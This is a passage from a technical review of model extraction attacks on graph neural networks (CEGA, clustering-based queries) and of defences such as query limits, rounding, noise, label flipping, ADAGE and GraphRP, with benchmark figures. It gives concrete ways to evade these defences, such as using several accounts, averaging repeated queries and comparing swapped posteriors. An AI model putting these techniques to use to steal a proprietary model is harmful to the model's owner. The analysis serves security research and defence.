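On RomanEmpire, a heterophilic graph made from the text of a Wikipedia article, the effect of a larger query budget depended strongly on the attack. MEA1 improved with each increase, from 54% to 77%, while CEGA stayed between 71% and 73%.

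### Choosing nodes one at a time

When queries are limited, the attacker's choice of nodes matters. A random sample can miss a class entirely, and a surrogate trained only on the target's outputs for that sample cannot learn to predict the missing class. If a class makes up a share $p$ of the nodes, the chance that $q$ random queries all miss it is about $(1-p)^q$. For a class with 2% of the nodes, this is 82% with 10 queries, 13% with 100 and under 0.01% with 500.

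CEGA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, uses each answer to choose the next query. The attacker holds a pool of nodes with their features and the edges between them, and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker queries two random nodes from each class and trains a first GCN on the answers.
2. They rank the remaining nodes by centrality, uncertainty and diversity.
3. They query the node with the best weighted average of the three ranks.
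4. They update the GCN with the new answer and return to step 2, until they have used 20 queries per class.
5. They train the final surrogate, a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units, on all the answers.

Centrality is the node's PageRank score, which is high for nodes with many well-connected neighbours:

$$r_v = \frac{1-\xi}{N} + \xi \sum_{w} \frac{r_w}{D_w}$$

Here $w$ runs over the neighbours of $v$, $D_w$ is the number of edges of $w$, $N$ is the number of nodes, and $\xi$ is usually 0.85. In the three-node example A–B–C, B scores 0.49, and A and C score 0.26 each.

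Uncertainty is the entropy of the current GCN's posterior for the node. A posterior of (0.55, 0.33, 0.12) has an entropy of 0.95, while a more confident posterior of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.39. High entropy suggests that the node lies near a class boundary, where the target's answer should improve the surrogate more.

For diversity, the attacker groups the embeddings of the queried nodes into as many clusters as there are classes. Each candidate belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre, and its score is

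$$0.8\, s\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\delta_v}\right) + 0.2\, s\!\left(\frac{1}{1+n_v}\right)$$

where $\delta_v$ is the distance to that centre, $n_v$ is the number of queried nodes in the cluster, and $s$ rescales values to between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues intend this score to favour classes with few queries so far. But the term that does so has a weight of only 0.2, so the score mostly rewards typical nodes.

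The weights of the three ranks change with the number of cycles $\gamma$:

$$\omega_1 = 0.2 + 0.6e^{-0.3\gamma}, \quad \omega_2 = 0.2 + 0.6(1 - e^{-0.3\gamma}), \quad \omega_3 = 0.2(1 - e^{-\gamma})$$

Centrality has the largest weight at first because it does not depend on the GCN, which is still poor, but uncertainty outweighs it from the third cycle on. Suppose candidate A ranks first for centrality, third for uncertainty and second for diversity, while candidate B ranks third, first and first. In the first cycle, their weighted ranks are 1.96 for A and 2.42 for B, so the attacker queries A. By the tenth cycle, they are 2.94 and 1.66, so the attacker queries B.

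#### Results at 20 queries per class

The pool contains 10% of the nodes, or 25% for Cora-Full, a larger version of Cora with 70 classes. The table shows fidelity, in percent, for random selection and for AGE, an earlier method for choosing which graph nodes to label. The last column shows fidelity when the attacker queries the whole pool.

| Dataset | Queries | Pool | Random | AGE | CEGA | Whole pool |
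|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS | 300 | 1,833 | 91.4 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 94.7 |
| Physics | 100 | 3,449 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 97.7 |
| Computers | 200 | 1,375 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 92.5 |
| Photo | 160 | 765 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Cora-Full | 1,400 | 4,948 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| DBLP | 100 | 1,772 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 88.5 |

CEGA gains 2 to 5 points over random selection, but it leads AGE by at most 2.2 points and is slightly behind it on CS. The gains over random selection are mostly larger in F1, at 4 to 10 points, so careful selection probably helps most with the rarer classes. All the methods start with two nodes from every class. A real attacker may not know the classes well enough to do that, and purely random queries would then do worse than they do in the table.

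A limit of 20 queries per class protects the target more on some graphs than on others. Querying the whole pool instead adds almost nothing on Cora-Full but 10 points on DBLP. On Physics, it adds only 1.8 points for 34 times as many queries, but the share of nodes on which the two models disagree falls from 4.2% to 2.3%, which could justify the extra queries for an attacker interested in reconnaissance.

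Wang and colleagues also removed each measure in turn. Without uncertainty, fidelity fell to 65.1% on DBLP and 90.2% on Physics, both lower than with random selection. Removing centrality lowered fidelity by 4.3 points on DBLP and by at most 2.6 elsewhere. Removing diversity changed mean fidelity by no more than 0.4 points on any dataset, and raised it slightly on two.

### Choosing all the nodes in advance

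Podhajski and colleagues' 2025 attack chooses every query before it sends the first one. The attacker first computes an embedding for each of their own nodes with a local encoder. For inductive targets this is the random encoder described earlier. The attacker then runs K-means, an algorithm that divides the embeddings $h_i$ into clusters with centres $\mu_j$ so as to make this sum small:

$$\sum_i \min_j \|h_i - \mu_j\|^2$$

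The number of clusters equals the number of queries allowed. The attacker queries the node nearest the centre of each cluster, then trains a head on the hard labels returned.

Suppose the attacker may query two nodes of the three-node graph, and the attacker's encoder only averages neighbours. The embeddings are (2, 1.5) for A, (1.67, 2) for B and (1.5, 2.5) for C. K-means groups B with C and leaves A alone, so the attacker queries A and either B or C. The target assigns A to class 1 and the other two to class 2, so the answers include both classes that occur in the graph. Two random queries would miss class 1 a third of the time.

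The table compares random and clustered queries for GraphSAGE targets, with 100 queries and the same random encoder.

| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8 | 76.9 → 82.5 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| CS | 93.9 | 74.2 → 78.4 | 74.5 → 79.2 |
| Physics | 96.0 | 86.0 → 91.2 | 87.8 → 92.7 |
| Photo | 93.0 | 85.0 → 86.8 | 87.8 → 89.8 |
| WikiCS | 72.5 | 63.0 → 65.5 | 71.4 → 73.6 |

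Clustering adds 2 to 6 points of fidelity. In a separate test on CS, averaged over 100 runs, clustered queries also covered more classes than random ones when the budget was small.

Podhajski and colleagues report 91% accuracy on Physics and say the previous best method needs roughly 5,000 queries for a similar result. Their own experiments show a much smaller advantage. The two-stage attack of Shen and colleagues reached 90.6% on Physics with 100 random queries and the same surrogate architecture, though it also received embeddings. A whole GCN trained on 100 random hard labels reached 89.9%. The low number of queries is due as much to Physics being an easy graph to copy as to the attack.

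#### Typical nodes and unusual ones

The same paper compares K-means with other selection rules. The table gives fidelity in percent.

| Rule | What it selects | Physics | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | The node nearest each cluster centre | 92.7 | 79.2 |
| Herding | Nodes whose average matches that of the whole dataset | 87.8 | 76.8 |
| Random | Any node | 87.8 | 74.5 |
| Margin | Nodes whose top two classes are almost tied | 83.4 | 76.1 |
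| Farthest-first | The node farthest from those already chosen | 77.2 | 55.0 |
| Entropy | The nodes with the most uncertain predictions | 54.1 | 58.1 |

Farthest-first selection spreads queries widely but tends to pick outliers, whose labels are a poor guide to ordinary nodes. The poor result for entropy is more surprising, since uncertainty was the most useful of CEGA's three measures. But CEGA combines uncertainty with centrality, starts with two nodes per class, and updates its GCN after every answer. Selecting by entropy alone may keep picking similar borderline nodes, though neither paper tests this explanation.

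With 100 queries on Physics, CEGA reached 95.8% fidelity and the clustering attack reached 92.7%. These results don't show that CEGA is the better method, because the two attacks were tested with different targets, surrogates and data splits, and random selection in CEGA's set-up already reached 93.2%. The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues includes CEGA but not the clustering attack.

### Ten queries and a self-supervised encoder

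For transductive targets, Podhajski and colleagues reduce the query budget to ten nodes. Even if Cora's seven classes were equally large, ten random queries would include all seven only about one time in ten. They would miss 1.5 classes on average, so a surrogate that predicts only the classes it has seen could average at most 79% accuracy.

Random encoders work less well on these citation graphs, so the attacker trains an encoder on all the nodes they hold, without class labels or queries. The training method, LaGraph, hides 5% of the input at a time and runs for 30 passes. The attacker then clusters the embeddings and trains a head as before. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of GIN surrogates that copy GCN targets.

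| Dataset | Target | Whole GIN, random queries | Self-supervised encoder, random queries | Self-supervised encoder, clustered queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 | 39.1 | 52.7 | 57.7 |
| Citeseer | 72.1 | 37.8 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| Pubmed | 80.0 | 57.1 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

Most of the gain comes from the encoder, which adds 12 to 26 points, while clustering adds only 1 to 5. With three runs per result, the 0.8-point gain on Pubmed could easily be chance. Clustering helped more in some other combinations; for example, it raised fidelity from 56.3% to 69.6% when a GCN copied a GAT target on Cora.

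### What a limit per account achieves

A limit of ten answers offers some protection, since the best surrogate in the table for Cora is 26 points less accurate than its target. But the limit has to be very low to have much effect. On Cora, the surrogate loses less than a point when MEA0's budget is cut from 1,000 answers to 500, and on Physics 100 answers are enough for a good copy. A client who screens payments for fraud may need more than 100 answers an hour.

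The query limit also doesn't restrict the attacker's own data. Unlabelled nodes are often much easier to get than answers, and Xu and colleagues note that many graphs with node features are public. An attacker can use all the unlabelled nodes to train an encoder and choose queries. Explanations can also make up for missing answers. In *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, the attack's advantage over plain teacher-student training was largest at the smallest query budgets.

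This data helps only if it resembles the owner's. Podhajski and colleagues simulated a mismatch on Physics by altering node features and removing edges. The surrogate's accuracy was 90.0% without changes, 88.5% with half the features altered and 77.3% with no edges. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* found that copies of a model trained on NCI109 got worse as the attacker's molecules became less similar to that dataset.

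An attacker can weaken the limit further by using several accounts. If each account gets $L$ answers a day, $m$ accounts collect $mLt$ answers in $t$ days. With a limit of 20 a day, five accounts could gather the 100 answers for Physics in one day, while one account would need five days. The clustering attack is easy to divide among accounts because the attacker knows every query in advance. CEGA needs each answer before it can choose the next node, but the accounts can take turns sending the queries.

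None of these experiments simulates an attacker with several accounts, so this is only a calculation. It assumes that the owner cannot tell that the accounts belong to the same attacker, and Zhao and colleagues list detection across users as an open problem.

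## Rounding, label-only answers and noise

An owner who cannot limit the number of answers can make each one less informative by rounding the posteriors, returning only the hard label, or adding random noise. These defences change only the returned outputs, so the model needs no retraining. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, they took less than 0.05 GB of memory on every dataset. However, honest clients get the same degraded answers as the attacker.

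### What rounding removes

Rounding to two decimals changes each probability $p$ by at most 0.005, but the effect on the underlying scores depends on $p$. The log-odds of a class against all the others combined, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, change fastest when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

| Reported probability | True probability | Log-odds | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.595 to 0.605 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.04 |
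| 0.90 | 0.895 to 0.905 | 2.14 to 2.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 to 0.995 | 4.18 to 5.29 | 1.11 |
| 1.00 | 0.995 or more | 5.29 or more | Unlimited |

Rounding therefore removes the most detail from confident answers. A client who reads a rounded probability of 0.99 cannot tell whether the class is 66 or 199 times as likely as all the others combined.

Rounding matters most to an attacker who solves equations for the weights. In the linear GNN from the three-node example, the exact posteriors of A and B gave a weight difference between classes 1 and 3 of (0, 1). Rounding the posteriors to two decimals, (0.55, 0.33, 0.12) and (0.40, 0.55, 0.05), changes the result to (−0.05, 1.08). Rounding to one decimal changes it to (0.76, 0.06), which is useless. The attacker can recover some precision by querying more nodes than there are unknowns and finding the best overall fit, or by choosing nodes with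 uncertain posteriors, which lose the least information to rounding.

Most GNN attackers train a surrogate instead, and rounding to two decimals hardly affects them. It changes each class probability they train on by at most 0.005, which is much less than the surrogate's errors during most of training.

### Rounding that loses the class

Much coarser rounding does affect surrogates, because it can hide which class had the highest probability. If a service uses two bits per probability, it can return only four values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The posterior (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) then becomes (1/3, 1/3, 0). Classes 1 and 2 are tied, so this vector is less useful for predicting the class than a hard label would be.

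With these levels, the top class remains identifiable if its probability exceeds one half, because it rounds to at least 2/3 and every other class rounds to at most 1/3. If its probability is below one half, it ties with any other class whose probability is above one sixth. With seven or more classes, all the probabilities can be below one sixth, and the service then returns only zeros.

The benchmark's 2-bit defence probably doesn't round probabilities to evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1. With those levels, one bit can preserve the predicted class only when its probability exceeds one half, and two bits preserve it in all those cases too, so accuracy should be at least as high with two bits as with one. But when Zhao and colleagues varied the precision on Cora, accuracy was 77.5% with one bit, 72.8% with two and 80.1% with four.

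Levels spaced 1/2 apart for one bit and 1/4 apart for two could produce this pattern. For example, a posterior over Cora's seven classes might have one value of 0.30, one of 0.20 and five of 0.10. Rounding to the nearest 1/2 turns the first value into 0.5 and the rest into 0, which preserves the class. Rounding to the nearest 1/4 turns both of the first two values into 0.25, so they tie. The four-level example therefore only illustrates how coarse rounding can fail.

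### What the defences cost clients and attackers

The table shows clients' accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer under each defence, and the fidelity of two attacks at the benchmark's 25% budget. MEA0 queries real nodes, while DFEA_I generates its own queries and is designed to learn from probabilities. The noise added to each class score is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.05 (small) or 0.20 (large). Without a defence, the targets' accuracy was 79.4% on Cora and 67.8% on CiteSeer.

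| Defence | Cora: clients' accuracy | Cora: fidelity, MEA0 | Cora: fidelity, DFEA_I | CiteSeer: clients' accuracy | CiteSeer: fidelity, MEA0 | CiteSeer: fidelity, DFEA_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label only | 79.6 | 92.9 | 89.2 | 68.8 | 91.6 | 87.7 |
| 2-bit rounding | 73.3 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 53.9 | 83.2 | 64.5 |
| Small noise | 79.4 | 92.3 | 88.8 | 67.6 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| Large noise | 79.2 | 89.7 | 87.2 | 66.3 | 86.2 | 80.8 |

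2-bit rounding lowers fidelity the most, but it also lowers clients' accuracy the most. Their accuracy is 6 points lower than with hard labels on Cora and 15 points lower on CiteSeer. On PubMed, clients lose only 0.6 points, and the fidelity of the two attacks falls by only about one point. The protection seems to come mainly from returning wrong classes, which honest clients also receive. A service could avoid this loss of accuracy by sending the hard label with the rounded vector, but the attacker could then train on the label.

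Fidelity in this table means agreement with the defended service, including its rounding and noise. A surrogate can therefore score low because the service's answers are hard to predict, even if it is a good copy of the underlying model. The benchmark also used the same twelve attacks that it uses on undefended targets. An attacker who knew about the rounding could discard ties, or use them as evidence that one of two classes is correct.

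Some of the rounding results look wrong. On AmazonRatings, the attack by Guan and colleagues reached exactly 100.0% fidelity for every seed with 2-bit rounding, while no other attack exceeded 90.4%. A fault in the evaluation seems more likely than a perfect copy.

#### The verification proxy

Zhao and colleagues also report a "verification proxy" for each defence, but it doesn't measure protection. For rounding and noise, it measures how often the protected model still returns the expected label on a set of marker inputs. Returning only hard labels never changes the label, so it scores 100% on all ten graphs, as a service with no defence presumably would.

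The proxy does not measure how hard the model is to steal. Label-only answers get a perfect score on Cora, even though MEA0 copies the model there with 92.9% fidelity. The lower score for 2-bit rounding, 83.7%, mostly reflects how often rounding changes the answer.

### Comparisons with an undefended target

The table above omits fidelity for undefended targets, and taking it from the benchmark's separate tests of attacks would be misleading. MEA1 had a fidelity of 64.7% on CiteSeer in those tests, but 91.6% at the same budget against targets that return only labels. Hiding the probabilities is unlikely to raise an attack's fidelity by 27 points, so the two sets of experiments probably used different versions of the attack.

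Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that includes undefended targets and tests hard labels and noise, but not 2-bit rounding. The table shows fidelity when MEA0 uses one GCN to copy another.

| Graph | No defence | Hard label only | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.5 | 87.4 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| CiteSeer | 79.7 | 87.6 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| PubMed | 94.9 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
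| OGBN-Arxiv | 83.6 | 78.7 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| RomanEmpire | 63.1 | 71.6 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| AmazonRatings | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 |

Adding noise made almost no difference, and returning only labels often helped the attacker, raising fidelity by 8 points on CiteSeer and by more than 8 on RomanEmpire. Zhao and colleagues suggest that on heterophilic graphs, the target's probabilities contain noise that hurts the surrogate, but this cannot be the whole explanation because CiteSeer is homophilic. A simpler possibility is that weak models give nearly flat posteriors, which provide little training signal about the top class. This would also fit the early result of DeFazio and Ramesh, whose surrogates copied the target better when trained on hard labels.

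Only OGBN-Arxiv shows a sizeable benefit from hiding probabilities, 4.9 points, but the standard deviations there are 4.2 and 6.8 points.

#### Links and whole graphs

For link prediction and graph classification, the benchmark includes 2-bit rounding alongside undefended targets. The table gives fidelity in percent.

| Task and attack | No defence | 2-bit rounding | Hard label only | Large noise |
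|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links in Cora, MEA0 | 95.3 | 84.9 | – | 94.2 |
| Links in Cora, DFEA_III | 94.4 | 28.9 | – | 91.1 |
| ENZYMES, MEA0 | 92.2 | 16.7 | 91.1 | 86.9 |
| ENZYMES, CEGA | 88.7 | 59.1 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| PROTEINS, MEA0 | 95.5 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| PROTEINS, CEGA | 97.1 | 94.7 | 97.8 | 97.5 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that 2-bit rounding is the only one of these defences that consistently lowers fidelity on both tasks. The largest drops are weak evidence of protection, though. In link prediction, five different attacks had a fidelity of exactly 28.9%, which is the share of real edges among the test pairs, so their surrogates had evidently learned to give the same answer for every pair. Always giving the opposite answer would have raised fidelity to 71.1%. An attacker would notice such a failure and retrain the surrogate.

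The undefended ENZYMES target was only a little better than random guessing. A model this weak probably gives nearly equal probabilities to several classes, and rounding erases the differences. MEA0's fidelity was 16.7%, no better than random guessing, but the rounded answers may be almost as useless to clients as to the attacker. On PROTEINS, which has two classes and a better target, CEGA lost only 2.4 points.

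### Why random noise averages out

Noise changes the top class only when it exceeds the gap between the leading scores. In the three-node example, node A's two highest scores are 2 and 1.5. If each score gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap of 0.5 gets noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The second class then overtakes the first about 24% of the time with $\sigma = 0.5$, about 4% of the time with $\sigma = 0.2$, and practically never with $\sigma = 0.05$.

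The results on Cora agree with this. Clients' accuracy stayed between 78.8% and 80.0% for noise up to 0.2, then fell to 72.9% at 0.5. But noise can change many answers with little effect on accuracy. On AmazonRatings, large noise changed 20% of the marker labels, while accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 41.6% for the label-only service. The changed answers were presumably near-ties, on which the model was wrong about as often with the noise as without it. Clients may still be annoyed to get different answers when they repeat a query.

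An attacker can use repeated queries to remove the noise. The average of $k$ independent answers has noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so 16 repeats reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05. The owner can prevent this by always returning the same noisy answer to the same query, but training also averages noise across different nodes. Suppose the target's true output for a node is $h$, the service returns $h + \varepsilon$, and the surrogate outputs $g$. If the noise has a mean of zero and does not depend on the node, the expected squared error is

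$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g - (h + \varepsilon)\|^2 = \|g - h\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

The last term does not involve $g$, so the best surrogate output is still $h$. The same holds for cross-entropy when the noise leaves the average posterior unchanged. Noise on the scores shifts the average posterior a little, but if every class gets the same amount of noise, the class with the highest original score still ranks first most often.

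A surrogate is trained on only one noisy answer per node, but it uses the same weights for all nodes. Nodes with similar features and neighbours get similar outputs, so the surrogate can't fit each node's noise separately unless it memorises the training nodes. If 100 similar nodes contribute to the same pattern, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of ten. Averaging works poorly with only a few queries. It fails if the distortion depends on the class, because the surrogate then learns the distortion as if it were part of the model. It also fails if the distortion depends on the client, as in defences that distort only suspicious queries.

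This averaging also means that the benchmark's first table probably overstates the effect of noise. On AmazonRatings, MEA0's fidelity to the service with large noise was 78.3%. If the noise changed ordinary labels as often as marker labels, even a perfect copy of the noiseless model would have had a fidelity of only about 80%. In the experiment with undefended targets, fidelity hardly changed, from 87.5% without noise to 87.9% with large noise, presumably because Zhao and colleagues compared the surrogate with the noiseless predictions there.

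### Noise on embeddings and t-SNE points

Podhajski and colleagues describe Gaussian noise as a possible defence for services that return embeddings, and list Shen and colleagues among those who have studied it. The loss in Podhajski and colleagues' two-stage attack uses unsquared distances. If the noise is equally likely in every direction, the average distance is still smallest at the true embedding, so this noise averages out too.

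Noise may do more lasting harm to honest clients than to the attacker. A client who trains a fraud detector on the service's embeddings can average out noise during training, but must then classify every new payment from a single noisy vector. The attacker needs the noisy vectors only to train the surrogate, which then computes its own embeddings without noise. In the three-node example, A's embedding directly gives its two highest scores, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would again change the client's result about 4% of the time.

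t-SNE points are for viewing, so clients can tolerate some noise if the clusters remain visible. But those clusters are also what the attacker uses to separate the classes. Noise strong enough to hide them from the attacker would spoil the plot.

### Flipping labels at random

A service that returns only hard labels can add noise by sometimes returning a wrong class. Podhajski and colleagues tested this defense with a 10% chance of a wrong label, against attackers with 100 queries. The table shows accuracy (in percent) rather than fidelity, because fidelity was probably measured against the flipped labels. The third column is calculated, assuming that a flipped label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Of the two attacks, only the two-stage one also receives embeddings.

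| Dataset | Target | Service with flips | Clustering attack | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8 | 85.3 | 82.5 → 79.1 | 77.2 → 72.0 |
| CS | 93.9 | 84.6 | 78.4 → 77.9 | 77.7 → 72.9 |
| Physics | 96.0 | 86.5 | 91.2 → 90.0 | 90.6 → 84.9 |
| Photo | 93.0 | 83.8 | 86.8 → 82.5 | 84.4 → 78.3 |
| WikiCS | 72.5 | 65.6 | 65.5 → 62.7 | 64.9 → 59.4 |

Honest clients lose about 9 points on average, while the clustering attack loses 2.4. On Physics, the stolen model was more accurate than the answers used to train it. With five classes, if the target always predicts class 1 in some area, about 90% of the labels returned there would be class 1 and 2.5% would be each of the other classes. A surrogate that learns the most common label in that area would still predict class 1 despite the flipped labels.

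The two-stage attack lost more, 5.5 points on average. The original version trains its head on the true classes, which flipping cannot affect, so the rerun probably trained it on the target's labels. Results varied more for a whole GCN trained on the labels, whose accuracy fell by 18 points on Reddit and 13 on Photo but changed by less than one point on the other three graphs.

Flipping is more effective when the attacker has only ten answers, because there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong, and few correct answers to offset it. On Pubmed, with a GCN target and surrogate, the attack with a self-supervised encoder and clustered queries fell from 67.0% to 57.2%. If answers to repeated queries are flipped independently, the attacker can query each node three times and take the majority answer, which reduces the error rate from 10% to at most 2.8%. This triples the number of queries,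 so flipping works best with a strict query limit.

### Who is stopped by withholding probabilities

Many attacks do not need probabilities. Without flipping, the clustering attack using only labels had higher fidelity than the two-stage attack using embeddings on four of the five graphs above. On the fifth, WikiCS, the two-stage attack led by 7.4 points. The comparison favours the clustering attack because only its queries were carefully chosen, but anyone who receives labels can choose queries this way.

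In the benchmark's data-free attacks, how much probabilities help the attacker depends on the query budget. The table gives the fidelity of DFEA_I (posteriors) and DFEA_II (hard labels) on undefended targets.

| Graph and answers | 5% budget | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, posteriors | 82.2 | 85.7 | 89.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Cora, hard labels | 79.9 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
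| CiteSeer, posteriors | 80.5 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| CiteSeer, hard labels | 76.9 | 80.8 | 85.6 | 90.1 | 93.6 |

On these two graphs, posteriors gave 2 to 4 points more fidelity than hard labels at the smallest budget, but hard labels were clearly better at the two largest. An attacker who receives posteriors can also read the labels from them, so withholding posteriors helps the owner only where the posterior attack is ahead. Here, that would lower the attacker's fidelity by a few points at small budgets. On OGBN-Arxiv, posteriors led by 4 to 6 points at every budget, perhaps because a posterior over 40 classes contains much more information than its top class.

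When Zhao and colleagues varied the service's output and the budget together, the type of output made little difference on Cora, where the best and worst types were never more than 1.7 points apart. On RomanEmpire, they differed by up to 12.1 points, but the earlier results suggest that labels may be the better output for the attacker there.

Withholding probabilities is much more effective against an attacker who wants the probabilities. A surrogate trained on labels may predict the right classes but with confidence unlike the target's, which matters for membership inference. Hard labels also remove the equations that would let an attacker solve for a linear model or a linear head. In the linear Pubmed example, an attacker with only labels would need about 20 times as many queries to get around this.

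Withholding confidence scores hurts clients who need them, and accuracy does not measure this harm. A bank may want to investigate every payment with a fraud probability above 20%, but a service that returns hard labels marks a payment as fraud only when fraud is the more likely class. The service could let each bank set its own threshold and return only whether a payment's fraud probability exceeds it. But if clients can change the threshold freely, an attacker can repeatedly halve the range containing the hidden probability and find it to within 0.01 in seven queries.

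## Detecting extraction and proving ownership

Rounding and uniform noise degrade an honest client's answers as much as an attacker's. A more selective defence distorts answers only when the queries look like extraction. ADAGE bases this decision on all of a client's queries so far, while GraphRP assesses each query separately. If both fail, the owner can still try to prove that someone else's model is a copy.

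### Tracking how far a client's queries spread

Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *ADAGE*, start from the idea that copying a whole model takes queries from all over the graph, while an honest client usually stays in one region. Before deployment, the owner divides the training graph into communities, groups of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest. The owner also computes each community's centroid, the average embedding of its nodes. The service then handles each query in three steps:

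1. It computes the queried node's embedding and finds the nearest centroid.
2. It adds that community to the list of those the account has reached, and calculates the share reached, $\tau$.
3. It distorts the answer by an amount that grows with $\tau$.

For posteriors, the service swaps the top class's probability with that of a randomly chosen class. The probability of a swap is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(10(1 - 2\tau))}$$

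For embeddings, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = 10^{-6}\left(10^{6\tau/\beta} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the share of communities at which the noise reaches a standard deviation of about 1. For t-SNE points, the noise goes into the embeddings before the service computes the plot. The table uses $\beta = 0.4$, the setting for the ACM graph.

| Share of communities reached | Chance of a swap | Noise on embeddings |
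|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.00003 |
| 20% | 0.25% | 0.001 |
| 30% | 1.8% | 0.03 |
| 40% | 11.9% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 32 |

On ACM, an attacker who made 226 queries to a GAT that returned posteriors got a surrogate with 88.5% accuracy. ADAGE reduced this to 36.9%, close to random guessing among three classes. Under ADAGE, clients who stayed in one community got 88.7% accuracy and those who used five got 86.8%, compared with 90.0% for the target without a defence. Constant noise could not separate attackers from clients. With a standard deviation of 5, it reduced accuracy for both to 36% or 37%.

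With embeddings, the attacker's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 32.0%. This attacker also has the true classes of the queried papers, and training on those alone would probably give an accuracy above 32%.

Xu and colleagues say that the service stores only one number per account, the share of communities reached. That number can't show whether a new query falls in a community the account has already visited, so the service also needs a list of visited communities. With 300 communities, the list takes 300 bits per account, far less than a log of every query.

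#### Ways around ADAGE

An attacker can stop before ADAGE seriously distorts the answers. Podhajski and colleagues' clustering attack needs only 100 hard labels to make a good copy on Physics. ADAGE uses 300 communities on that graph, so 100 queries can reach at most a third of them, and the chance of a swap never exceeds 3.4%. On average, fewer than one of the 100 answers would be wrong. The same attack still worked well when the service flipped 10% of its labels, so ADAGE with these settings would barely affect it.

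Knowing the communities also helps the attacker. An attacker who knew them exactly and kept most queries within one community reached 55.2% accuracy from embeddings on ACM. Repeating each query and averaging the answers helped little at 200 repeats per node, and even with 2,000 repeats the surrogate was about 14 percentage points less accurate than it was without the defense.

An attacker who repeats a query can undo a swap better by comparing the answers than by averaging them. Once an account has reached every community, the posterior (0.55, 0.33, 0.12) appears equally often in its original form, as (0.33, 0.55, 0.12) and as (0.12, 0.33, 0.55). The average wrongly puts class 2 first. Comparing the versions shows that class 2 has 0.33 in two of the three and class 3 has 0.12 in two, which leaves 0.55 for class 1. A few dozen repeats would make this pattern clear. As with ordinary noise,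 the owner can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same query, as Xu and colleagues suggest.

An attacker who uses several accounts is harder to counter. For embeddings, the service can transform each account's vectors differently, for example by reordering their numbers, so that the attacker has to learn a translation between accounts. On ACM, surrogate accuracy rose from 53.8% with two accounts to 70.7% with twenty, and learning the translation took 0.9 and 6.2 hours respectively. Those times may overstate the difficulty, because if noise is low, 257 shared queries are enough to solve directly for an affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) between two sets of 256-number embeddings.

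ADAGE has no such transformation for posteriors or labels. Ten accounts that each queried a different tenth of the communities would together get almost undistorted answers about the whole graph. Xu and colleagues suggest identity checks, or puzzles that add computing time to each query.

Some honest clients, such as a shop that wants recommendations for its whole catalogue, also need answers from many communities. Xu and colleagues call such clients rare exceptions. But the share of communities a client has reached never falls, so even one with moderately varied queries could eventually stop getting accurate answers.

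### Checking each graph's structure

GraphRP, introduced in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, protects models that classify whole graphs and keeps no record of clients. It leaves the target's weights unchanged and adds a gate and a set of learned perturbations, which work as follows:

1. The gate summarises the input graph as a vector of structural statistics. These include the number of edges per node, how often a node's neighbours share an edge, and the largest eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix that the contrastive attack also uses.
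2. It measures the squared distance $d$ from this vector to the nearest of five prototypes, typical vectors that K-means found among the owner's training graphs.
3. It converts the distance into a number between 0 and 1, $\alpha = 1/(1 + e^{-10(d - \theta)})$, where $\theta$ is a learned threshold.
4. Each layer $l$ adds a perturbation to the embedding of every node, scaled by $\alpha$:

$$\tilde{H}^{(l)} = H^{(l)} + \alpha\,\lambda \tanh(\delta^{(l)})$$

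The vector $\delta^{(l)}$ is learned, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the perturbation. If $\theta$ is 0.5, a graph at distance 0.1 gets $\alpha = 0.02$, so its answer barely changes, while a graph at distance 0.9 gets $\alpha = 0.98$ and nearly the full perturbation.

The owner trains the perturbations to give correct classes on the owner's own graphs and to move the posteriors at least a set KL divergence from the original ones on graphs from elsewhere, which stand in for attack queries. The same graph always gets the same perturbation, so an attacker cannot average it away by repeating a query.

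The table shows results, in percent, when GraphSAGE surrogates learned from posteriors.

| Dataset | Clients' accuracy: undefended → GraphRP | Surrogate: undefended | Surrogate: best earlier defence | Surrogate: GraphRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 94.5 → 93.2 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| ENZYMES | 66.3 → 64.7 | 56.1 | 48.2 | 36.4 |
| NCI1 | 84.5 → 81.6 | 63.5 | 58.6 | 52.1 |

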